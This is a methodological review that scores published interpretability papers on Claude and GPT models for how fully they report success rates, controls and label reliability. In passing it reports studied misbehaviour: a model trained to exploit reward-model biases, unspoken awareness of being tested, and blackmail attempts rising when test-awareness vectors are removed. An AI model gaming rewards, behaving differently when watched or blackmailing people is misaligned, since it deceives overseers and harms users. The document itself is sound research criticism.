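Lindsey and colleagues deserve credit for reporting that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, since many papers would have shown only the successes. But they don't give the number of prompts or a rule for deciding whether an insight was satisfying. The 95% Wilson interval would run from 14% to 40% if they tried 40 prompts, and from 21% to 29% if they tried 400.

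The missing criterion matters more than the interval. A prompt might fail because the graph was too complex to read or because an intervention contradicted the researchers' explanation, and only the second would count against their conclusions.

Ameisen and colleagues describe some failures. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depends on attention, which the method doesn't explain. For a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The papers also report failed interventions. For example, activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays.

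One good case may be enough to show that a mechanism exists, but the success rate becomes important when a company wants to use the method to check a model for hidden goals. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden goal lies behind some answer, and that the method would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability falls only to

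(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%

Lindsey and colleagues reach the same conclusion, warning that failing to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Half the poems, and 70% of the attempts

The poetry study has the clearest success rate in the two papers, but it still leaves some details unclear. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. As a good control, they also tried steering at each position in the poem and found that it worked only at the line break.

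Anthropic found features for planned words in about half of the poems it examined, but gives no count. It offers two possible explanations for the rest: the dictionary lacks the right features, or Haiku doesn't always plan ahead. These explanations have very different implications, and the papers contain no test that distinguishes them.

The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly sampled poems, and 70% of the lines ended in the inserted word. This figure measures how well an artificial plan controls the ending, so it isn't an estimate of the share of rhymes Haiku plans on its own.

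The 70% figure presumably covers two attempts at each of the 25 poems, or 35 successes out of 50, because 70% of 25 is 17.5. The 95% confidence interval would then be 56% to 81%. If both attempts at a poem always have the same outcome, there are only 25 independent results, and the interval widens to about 50% to 84%.

The criterion for success is also unclear. One line listed under success cases, from a "rabbit" insertion, ends in "a timid hare". The team may have counted near-synonyms, or the poem may have qualified because the "green" insertion worked on it. A sentence stating the scoring rule would have settled this.

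### Interventions that could not fail

The intervention method used in these papers guarantees some of the results, so those results don't test the researchers' predictions. The researchers change a group of features, hold the altered MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, and let Haiku run normally from there.

Suppose researchers suppress "Dallas" and hold the outputs fixed up to layer 10 (an invented number). If a "Texas" feature reads from layer 8, its activity has to change by the amount the arrow predicts, because the graph and the intervention use the same weights. The intervention tests the graph only after layer 10, where the rest of Haiku could counteract the change or be unaffected by it. Ameisen and colleagues explain that if feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A weakens B "for free". Only the effects on C and the final answer are informative.

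This is an excellent disclosure, and few readers would have worked it out for themselves. It would be more useful with a count of the confirmed arrows that were certain in advance. Without that count, it is safest to give most weight to changes in Haiku's output, such as the change to "Sacramento", as Lindsey and colleagues recommend.

The choices of intervention layer and strength also make the effects look stronger. The researchers typically tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect, and they call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". To turn a request for the opposite of "small" into a request for a synonym, they had to set the "synonym" features to six times their normal activity. A random feature might also change the answer at that strength and at the best of several layers, so the obvious control is to run the same search on random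 features of similar strength.

The best-reported interventions come from a different model, which Anthropic deliberately trained to please the flawed reward models used in AI training. When asked about law schools, this model ended its answer by telling the user to call 911 in 42% of 50 samples and by encouraging the user to vote in 56%. After the researchers suppressed features related to the reward models' flaws, the rates fell to 6% and 0%. Anthropic reports the number of samples and both sets of rates, but all 50 samples continue the same conversation.

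### Fidelity figures for two models

Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on both Haiku and 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. In the introduction, they say that the replacement model matches the original's output in about 50% of cases. The evaluation section shows that this figure is for 18L, but the sentence in the introduction doesn't name the model, so a reader could easily assume it is for Haiku.

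| Measure | 18L | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Same next token as the original model | 50% | Not found |

The 50% match rate for 18L comes from a deliberately hard test. The researchers used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, because easier tokens would have raised the score. Haiku's reconstruction error is almost twice as high as 18L's, so its replacement model may well match less often, but the two models are too different to estimate how much less.

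The researchers also disturbed 18L and its replacement in the same way and compared the resulting changes inside each model. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers, which is a reason for caution about long chains of arrows. The methods paper also reports a correlation of 0.72, based on 20 prompts, between the influence that the graphs predict and the measured effect of removing a feature, but it doesn't identify the model used in this test.

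### Labels that people chose by hand

The researchers had a rare chance to check their labels on arithmetic, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, a step on the way to that sum. They point out that labeling errors must be worse for features related to refusal, where nobody can list every possible case.

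Grouping features is also a matter of judgement, and another team might have grouped the same ones differently. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say Austin" in a diagram therefore stands for several narrower features that a person chose to combine.

### What outsiders have been able to repeat

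Two months after the papers, Anthropic released software that draws attribution graphs for popular open models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode. These replications and extensions are valuable evidence about the method, but Anthropic took part in them, and they are only indirect evidence about Haiku.

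### An update with a denominator

A result on the same model can be much clearer when readers know the number of attempts, as in an informal update from November 2025. Anthropic gave Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Steering against a single feature, which they call "refuse and redirect", raised it to 93%.

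These percentages correspond to 62 and 120 correct answers, from which readers can calculate intervals of 40% to 57% under the harmful statement and 87% to 96% after steering. The intervals are far apart. Because the questions have right answers, success doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of whether an insight is satisfying.

Guessing between two options would give 50%, so we would expect a score near 48.1% if the harmful statement made the choice random. A model that deliberately withheld the right answer should score close to zero. The near-chance score fits the researchers' proposed mechanism. Haiku's "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, but the refusal feature interfered with the attention heads that normally select that option, so both options received similar attention.

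The update also includes a baseline of 1,000 random pairs of features. The interaction between the refusal feature and a "harm detection" feature was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for those pairs. The update discloses that suppressing "harm detection" on the correct option failed to reliably restore the right answers, although raising it on the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%.

The update still omits the steering strength and any result for steering against a random feature. The researchers don't say whether they dropped questions that Haiku originally got wrong, which would explain the perfect starting score. They also seem to have found the feature using the same 129 questions they used to test it. The update gets no total score because it is an informal post, but it reports success rates more completely than the two full papers.

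### The earlier paper on Claude 3 Sonnet

Circuit tracing grew out of work on single features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The best-known feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its maximum activity, the model described itself as the bridge.

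| Item | Evidence in the 2024 paper | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and site | Claude 3 Sonnet as released on 4 March 2024, at the middle layer | 1 |
| 2. Claim and assumptions | Aims to show that interpretable features exist and names the hypotheses behind the method, but not what the steering results assume | 0.5 |
| 3. Case flow | Says that the team picked the first examples for their clear meanings, but not how many features it examined | 0.5 |
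| 4. Timing | Labels came only from the text that activates a feature. Nothing found on when the team fixed its measures | 0.5 |
| 5. Success rate | Features for about 60% of London's boroughs. No rate found for steering | 0.5 |
| 6. Tool fidelity | At least 65% of variance explained. No loss recovered found | 0.5 |
| 7. Intervention effect | Strengths as multiples of a feature's maximum. No number of trials found | 0.5 |
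| 8. Baselines and nulls | 100 random features compared with 100 random neurons. No steering with random directions found | 0.5 |
| 9. Variability | Three dictionary sizes. No repeated training runs found | 0.5 |
| 10. Label reliability | Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations for each of four features. No general measure of how many cases a feature misses | 0.5 |
| 11. Materials | Cites safety and competition as reasons for secrecy, without a full list of what is withheld | 0.5 |
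| 12. Interests and outside checks | Names Anthropic as the authors' employer. No shareholdings or outside tests found | 0.5 |

The total is 6.5, one point below the circuit-tracing papers, a gap that could come from ordinary disagreement between assessors. Item 2 gets a half mark here, but Lin and Liu's coder was stricter and found no explicit assumptions in the paper.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. This negative result is useful because it shows that a missing feature doesn't mean the model lacks the concept.

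The team studied single features at one layer in 2024 and chains of features across the whole model in 2025. It also became more open about how often its method fails. The researchers first called steering "remarkably effective" without giving a success rate, but in the later project they estimated how often tracing worked and explained which interventions proved nothing.

Some reporting got worse between 2024 and 2025. Templeton and colleagues had another model grade how well four of their named features matched the text that activated them, whereas the 2025 papers give no such scores for the features in the Dallas or poetry diagrams. The 2024 paper also discloses that Anthropic withheld the model's size and the units on certain plots for safety and competitive reasons. The 2025 papers don't appear to give a reason for keeping Haiku's weights and dictionary private, although the same explanation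 would have been enough.

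## Scoring Anthropic's papers on introspection, activation descriptions and the workspace

In circuit tracing, people named the features by hand, and readers had no general figure for how often the names were right. In three later Anthropic papers, the words that describe a model's internals come from a language model. In the first, Claude reports on its own internal state. In the second, a specially trained copy of Claude describes an activation in sentences. The third uses the model's own weights to match activations with words in its vocabulary. These methods remove much of the hand labelling, but readers need to know how often the model's words are wrong.

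### Asking Claude whether it notices an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tests whether Claude can notice a change to its own activations. The paper first appeared in October 2025. To represent a concept such as dust, Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about dust", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

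v(dust) = activation for "dust" − average activation for 100 other words

In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half of the trials. He asked whether it detected one. While the model read the question and wrote its answer, he added v, multiplied by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8, to the activations at one layer.

A trial succeeded if the model answered coherently, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the thought before or as it mentioned the word. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is odd. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. In one failed trial, with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

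| Models | Correct detections at the best layer and strength | False alarms with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Seven other released Claude models | Lower, with exact rates only in a chart | 0 in 100 trials |
| Variants trained to avoid refusals | Mixed; Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 clearly beat their false-alarm rates | Sometimes high |
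| Base models, before training as an assistant | No better than their false-alarm rates | Fairly high |

Each combination of model, layer and strength had 50 trials, so a 20% success rate is about 10 successes, with a 95% interval of 11% to 33%. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%.

The 20% is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, and picking the best result tends to overstate the true rate. If there were 40 combinations, each with a true rate of 10%, the best one would still show 20% or more about 63% of the time. Such a large overstatement seems unlikely, because a reworded question gave 18% in another 50 trials, and the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, also worked best in a second experiment.

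Lindsey also checked whether the injections make the model more likely to say yes to any question. He asked 20 unrelated questions to which the answer is no, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, and the injections didn't produce more yeses. Another control used random vectors, which don't stand for any known concept. They had to be stronger than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. Part of the ability may therefore be detecting that an activation is unusual, without identifying much of what it means.

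The result also depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. The evidence supports his claim that the ability exists in some circumstances but is very unreliable. It doesn't show that Claude's ordinary remarks about itself are accurate.

### Describing an activation in sentences

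The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026 consists of two copies of the model being studied. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from those paragraphs alone.

Untrained copies write nonsense, so the team first trains them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. It then trains the verbalizer and reconstructor together, rewarding the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original activation and training the reconstructor to bring it closer. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the unexplained share in item 6 of the checklist.

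The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end, so the final descriptions still miss 20% to 40% of the variance. The team first scales all activations to the same length, so the FVE covers only their direction. The paper does not report how well Claude performs when the reconstructions replace its activations.

This training rewards good reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. For example, the verbalizer wrongly described a passage on Korean history as mentioning a particular historical record. The paper reports that false claims about the text occur at a "substantial rate" that stays roughly flat during training, and it charts the rates. Claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. These patterns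 are useful for reading the descriptions, but the team could test them only on claims about the text, because nobody has correct answers against which to check claims about what the model was thinking.

### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognises a test without saying so. They pick 50 random words from its response, generate a description at each, and have another model check whether it mentions a test. If even one of the 50 does, they count the whole transcript as aware. This rule magnifies small error rates:

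share of transcripts wrongly flagged = 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

where q is the chance that a single description wrongly mentions a test, assuming that the errors are independent. If q is 0.1%, the rule flags about 5% of transcripts by mistake, and if q is 1%, it flags about 39%.

The team estimated the background rate by applying the rule to 50 transcripts of real coding work, and flagged two (4%). The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. But the interval for 2 out of 50 is 1% to 13%, so rates only slightly above 5% are weak evidence. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, which suggests that the background rate for ordinary work is below 4%.

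Better evidence comes from experiments that should change whether the model believes it is being tested. Adding a vector for being tested raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the measure. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though some differences were small enough to be noise. The team concludes that the measure is useful for comparisons but warns that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time. On a blackmail test, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning did.

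### How the team chose and checked its case studies

Many of the case studies come from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user brought up vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed the drink to champagne. Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions named the language well before the model switched to it and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

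This pattern led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. This is strong corroboration because anyone with access to the data can check it without trusting the descriptions.

In another case, the team rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram used in circuit tracing, supported this.

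A third study used a system prompt that promised a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. Odd answers became more common, and adding a random vector had less effect. But the paper discloses that the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and "appears non-replicable on the public API", so outsiders probably can't reproduce it.

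The paper doesn't report how many transcripts the team examined this way, or how many plausible descriptions led to no finding. An auditor deciding whether to rely on the tool would need both numbers.

### The auditing benchmark

For a more systematic test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved oddly. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

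| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause |
| Everything | The agent won more often |
| Only the first stage, which contained documents about the biases | No benefit, because a simple search already worked well |

Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. The comparison is valuable because it includes rival tools and a case where the new one didn't help. The exact win rates are in a chart, and the text doesn't give the number of runs behind them.

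Two disclosures make the result less impressive. First, the team used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When it trained the tool at a later layer, the descriptions no longer mentioned reward models. An auditor wouldn't know which layer to use in an unfamiliar model. Second, the team changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, the kind its own tool produces. The team had a good reason, since the old rule had missed reports that did establish the cause, but readers would benefit from seeing the results under both rules.

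### Reading words with the Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a method that needs no second language model. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer, the team calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the activation at the last layer, both at the same word and at later ones. It averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get one table, J, per layer. The lens then turns an activation h into scores for every word in the vocabulary:

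scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the model's final step, which converts activations into word scores; "norm" rescales the activation, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Each word also has a direction in the activations, called a lens vector, so the team can exchange one concept for another by swapping the amounts of their two vectors in the activation.

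According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small amount of information widely available for speech and reasoning, while most processing stays unconscious. The paper argues that lens vectors play a similar role in Claude, but takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

| Experiment | Sample | Main result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping an unspoken step in a question | 50 questions per model | The answer changed to match in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5, and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Swapping the answers themselves, which took effect at later layers |
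| Splitting each unspoken step into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder | 90 questions | Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of cases | 28% for the remainder, and 6% when the team also kept the lens part fixed |
| Making the same swap in different kinds of question | 192 trials | 76 successes (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength | Sixteen kinds of question, reported separately |
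| Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at each word | 14 tasks and a collection of ordinary text | Multi-step reasoning fell to near zero in the strongest version, while simple classification hardly changed | Removing random directions |
| Removing 28 vectors for words such as "fake" and "simulation" from a blackmail test | 180 runs with the removal and 180 without | Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 | Not found: removal of unrelated words |

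Some of the paper's other results are almost guaranteed. The team defines lens vectors by their effect on what the model says, so swapping the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" vector unsurprisingly changes the sport the model names. Questions with an unspoken step are a harder test. Sonnet 4.5 has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which doesn't mention a spider. When the team swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

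The "ant" vector might contain a trace of "6", so the team compared the animal swap with a direct swap of the answers. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, which is consistent with the model first identifying the animal and then recalling how many legs it has. This is an excellent control because it tests a specific alternative explanation.

In the 192 trials at normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 cases with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. The team suggests that the lens may not detect how Claude represents small numbers, or that Claude may calculate with them outside the workspace. The trials reuse the same few concepts, so they aren't 192 independent attempts.

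The blackmail result matters most for safety, but its controls are weaker. With no vectors removed, Sonnet 4.5 often recognised the scenario as a test and never tried blackmail. After the 28 vectors were removed, it tried in 7% of runs (interval 4% to 12%), though the 180 runs used only six prompts. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test had been suppressing some misbehaviour. They might be right, but removing 28 active vectors could also impair the model's judgement in other ways. An equally large removal of unrelated vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

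Another experiment in the paper includes a check of this kind. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupts a task, and its dishonesty score on uninterrupted tasks fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 vectors for related words from the trained model raised its score to 0.22. The same removal left the original Haiku 4.5 at 0.25, so removing these vectors doesn't make every model less honest.

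### Twelve marks for three papers

As before, the marks are one assessor's judgement of what the papers report.

| Item | Lindsey, introspection | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, activation descriptions | Gurnee and colleagues, workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and site | **1.** Nine released models; best layer about two-thirds through | **1.** Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with relative depths | **1.** Mainly Sonnet 4.5; workspace from 38% to 92% of the depth |
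| 2. Claim and assumptions | **1.** Defines introspection by four criteria and says it doesn't directly show the fourth | **1.** Says the awareness measure supports comparisons, not absolute levels | **1.** Lists the properties it tests and the differences from a brain |
| 3. Case flow | **1.** 50 randomly chosen words; says that the opening examples are "intentionally cherry-picked" | **0.5.** Counts for the awareness tests. Not found: how many audit transcripts the team tried | **0.5.** Counts for most experiments. Not found: how the team chose its audit examples |
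| 4. Timing | **0.5.** Chose the layer and strength after the search. Not found: a prior plan | **0.5.** Froze the auditing grader before the full set of runs. Not found: a prior plan | **0.5.** Calls one boundary of the workspace "somewhat post-hoc". Not found: a prior plan |
| 5. Success rate | **0.5.** Rates, trials and criteria. Not found: 95% intervals | **0.5.** Rates for many tests. Not found: the number of auditing runs | **1.** Counts, criteria and 95% intervals for main experiments |
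| 6. Tool fidelity | **Not applicable.** No tool stands in for the model | **0.5.** FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Not found: effect on Claude's performance | **1.** Agreement with Claude's output at each layer, and share of variance |
| 7. Intervention effect | **1.** Strengths, 50 trials per setting, and side effects such as garbled text | **0.5.** Strengths and some side effects. Not found: number of poems generated | **1.** Strengths, trials and effects on 14 tasks |
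| 8. Baselines and nulls | **1.** No injection, random vectors and unrelated questions | **1.** Sparse autoencoders, data search and a random vector | **1.** Two older lenses, random directions and random attention heads |
| 9. Variability | **1.** Reworded questions, other layers and other models | **0.5.** Three models and several stages of training. Not found: a repeat from another random start | **1.** Lenses built from 1 to 1,000 texts, and reworded instructions |
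| 10. Label reliability | **0.5.** Prints the grading instructions. Not found: a comparison with human grades | **1.** Measures false claims; 97% agreement with people on 186 awareness grades | **0.5.** Tests the lens on known concepts, but has no general error rate |
| 11. Materials | **0.5.** Prompts, word lists and grading instructions. Not found: reasons for withholding the rest | **0.5.** Training code and tools for open models. Not found: reasons for withholding Claude's | **0.5.** Lens code and prompts. Not found: reasons for withholding Claude's lenses |
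| 12. Interests and outside checks | **0.5.** Anthropic affiliation and outside readers. Not found: shareholdings or outside tests | **0.5.** Anthropic affiliations. Not found: shareholdings or outside tests on Claude | **0.5.** Names many readers. Not found: shareholdings or outside tests on Claude |
| Total | 8.5 out of 11 (77%) | 8 out of 12 (67%) | 9.5 out of 12 (79%) |

All three totals are higher than the 7.5 for the circuit-tracing papers, but assessors could easily disagree by enough to change the order. The full mark for Lindsey on item 3 is generous, since he doesn't say how many hand-made examples he tried before choosing the ones in the opening figures. But his main rate doesn't depend on those examples.

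Gurnee and colleagues give the best account of success rates, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do more to measure false labels. False labels matter when researchers search long transcripts for worrying words. A transcript of 2,000 words read at 15 layers, with ten top words each time, produces 300,000 entries, so "fake" or "secret" may appear somewhere by chance even if the lens works well. The workspace paper's team checked this on 40 coding prompts, where deception words appeared often in models trained to cheat and almost never in the comparison model. A similar count on ordinary transcripts would make the individual audit examples much easier to judge.

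All three papers are weak on item 4. The researchers often say which choices they made after seeing the results, which is helpful, but none mentions a dated plan.

Success rates from related experiments can also measure different things. To count towards Lindsey's 20%, Claude had to notice an injected thought and name it. Gurnee and colleagues report 54%, but they began Claude's answer with the claim that it had detected a thought, so Claude only had to name it. A reader who compared the two figures could wrongly conclude that introspection had improved.

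The three papers support one another less than papers from separate teams would, because Lindsey is an author of all three and several of his colleagues worked on two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they used independent methods, meaning different techniques rather than different people. Different techniques protect against the quirks of a single tool, but not against a mistaken expectation that the whole team shares.

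### What open models can show about Claude

Anthropic released more with the two 2026 papers than the half marks for item 11 suggest. Outsiders can use its code to train their own verbalizers, or use the already trained ones for open models. They can also run the lens on open models and reuse the prompts from the Claude experiments. Neuronpedia hosts demonstrations of both tools.

Some university laboratories could afford to use these methods. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The lens needs much less compute, and with as few as ten texts it did better than two older methods on Sonnet 4.5.

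Outsiders can use these tools to run controls that the papers lack. They could give a verbalizer the activation from an unrelated text, or a random vector, and count how often its output still describes the model as suspecting a test. If this happened often, the awareness results for Claude would be much less trustworthy. A low rate would increase confidence in the method, but the verbalizer for Claude is a different network with its own errors.

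Results vary even among Anthropic's own models. The verbalizer for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for the two Haiku models, and the swaps of unspoken steps worked less often on Haiku 4.5 than on the larger models. So an error rate measured on an open model may not hold for Claude. A failed reproduction on an open model would also be hard to interpret, because that model might lack an ability that Claude has.

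Kulveit's experiment on Qwen 32B, in which the prompt made a large difference, shows what outsiders can add to the introspection paper. The result makes it more plausible that Claude's ability is real and depends on the prompt. It can't confirm the 20% figure for Opus 4.1, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject anything into that model.

### What outside readers checked

Anthropic also asked outsiders to read drafts. Lindsey thanks eight people for feedback, including the philosopher David Chalmers. He also thanks Derek Shiller for inspiring a control experiment that Lindsey added in a revision. Gurnee and colleagues thank 23 people besides their Anthropic colleagues. Among them are Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, and Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

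Such readers can notice a missing control, a misused theory or an overstated claim, and Shiller's suggestion shows that their comments can improve the experiments. But the papers credit them with feedback on drafts, not with measurements on Claude. A neuroscientist who finds the comparison with the brain convincing has assessed the argument but had to take the success rates on trust.

The same applies when a company invites outsiders to publish commentaries on its work. A commentary is more useful than a name in the acknowledgements because it shows readers any objections, but readers may mistake a famous expert's favourable commentary for verification. Each commentator should say whether they read the paper, examined the raw results, ran the code on an open model or tested Claude itself. They should also say whether the company paid them or could edit the text, as METR did in its reviews.

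Commentators could test Anthropic's tools without access to the weights. For example, a commentator could collect 200 transcripts, half from evaluations and half from real use, remove obvious clues to which is which, and withhold the labels from Anthropic. Anthropic would run its tools on all 200 and return every score, and the commentator would calculate how well the scores separate the two groups.

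## Scoring OpenAI's papers on GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI's most prominent papers on the internals of its closed models are *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The first presents a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The second uses a smaller dictionary to investigate why GPT-4o can behave maliciously after training on bad advice about a single subject, such as car repair.

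### A dictionary for GPT-4

Older sparse autoencoders penalise activity, which makes the active features weaker than they should be. Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps only the k strongest features on each token. They trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens of text, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Only 7% of its features were "dead", meaning that they did not activate for 10 million tokens. In some of their tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of features were dead.

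Their first quality measure is reconstruction error, the share of variance that the dictionary misses. For GPT-4 they fitted a formula to the error L of dictionaries with n features, k of them active:

L = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

With k = 32 and 16 million features, the formula predicts an error of about 30%. About 20 of those 30 percentage points come from the second term, which doesn't depend on n, so even an infinitely large dictionary would be predicted to miss about a fifth of the variance at k = 32. Gao and colleagues suspect that part of the activations has little structure to learn. They ran out of computing power before the 16-million-feature dictionary finished improving, so its error would be higher than the formula predicts for the same k. That error appears only in a chart, and the dictionary's k isn't given in the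 text.

### Quality as equivalent training compute

The second measure is downstream loss, which shows how much worse GPT-4 predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Researchers usually report this as the percentage of loss recovered compared with replacing the activations with zeros, and the large dictionary scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues put that figure in a footnote because even a poor reconstruction looks good compared with zeros.

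They prefer to convert the loss into training compute. A language model's loss falls fairly predictably as its developer spends more computing power on training, so one can ask how much a developer would need to spend to reach a given loss:

equivalent compute = C(H*) / C(H)

Here H is GPT-4's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and C is the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. The result was 10%, meaning that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

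The figures of 98.2% and 10% describe the same dictionary. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-4's normal loss were 2 and its loss with zeros were 10. Recovering 98.2% of the difference would leave the loss 0.144 above normal, and the probability GPT-4 gives to the correct next word would typically fall by 13%. Because loss improves slowly with compute, that increase could easily cancel out the benefit of ten times more training compute.

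Equivalent compute is a good measure for closed models, since it shows how much damage was done without revealing the loss or the training budget. But readers can't check the conversion, because Gao and colleagues don't give the curve that links loss to compute. An average loss also doesn't show which abilities got worse. The 10% figure covers a single layer, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 would perform if dictionaries replaced the activations at every layer.

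### Which results are about GPT-4

The paper has three more measures, and two of them appear only for GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Charts and the fitted formula | Charts |
| Downstream loss | 10% equivalent compute; 98.2% of loss recovered | Charts |
| Probe loss | Charts for three dictionaries, with a baseline of 0.600 | Charts |
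| Explainability | Not found | Precision and recall of simple descriptions |
| Sparsity of effects | Not found | Removing a feature affects 10% to 14% of possible outputs |

Probe loss tests whether the dictionary contains features that people would expect. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the language of a text, the researchers fitted a probe to every feature separately and kept the best one. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50%" would give 0.693. Doing the same with the individual numbers in GPT-4's activations gave the baseline of 0.600. The large dictionary beat this, but its 16 million features gave it many more chances of a good match than the baseline had. Repeating the test with 16 million random directions would show how much of the advantage comes from the number of candidates.

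The explainability measure tests whether a short description predicts when a feature is active. One feature in earlier work responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" covers all those cases but also many where the feature is inactive, so it has good recall and poor precision. Gao and colleagues used software to write descriptions as patterns of tokens with gaps, then measured their precision and recall. They show one success, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, alongside a failure, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

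To measure the sparsity of effects, they removed one feature at a time and recorded v, the list of changes in the scores of all V words in the vocabulary over T = 16 positions:

share of outputs affected = (‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂)² / (V × T)

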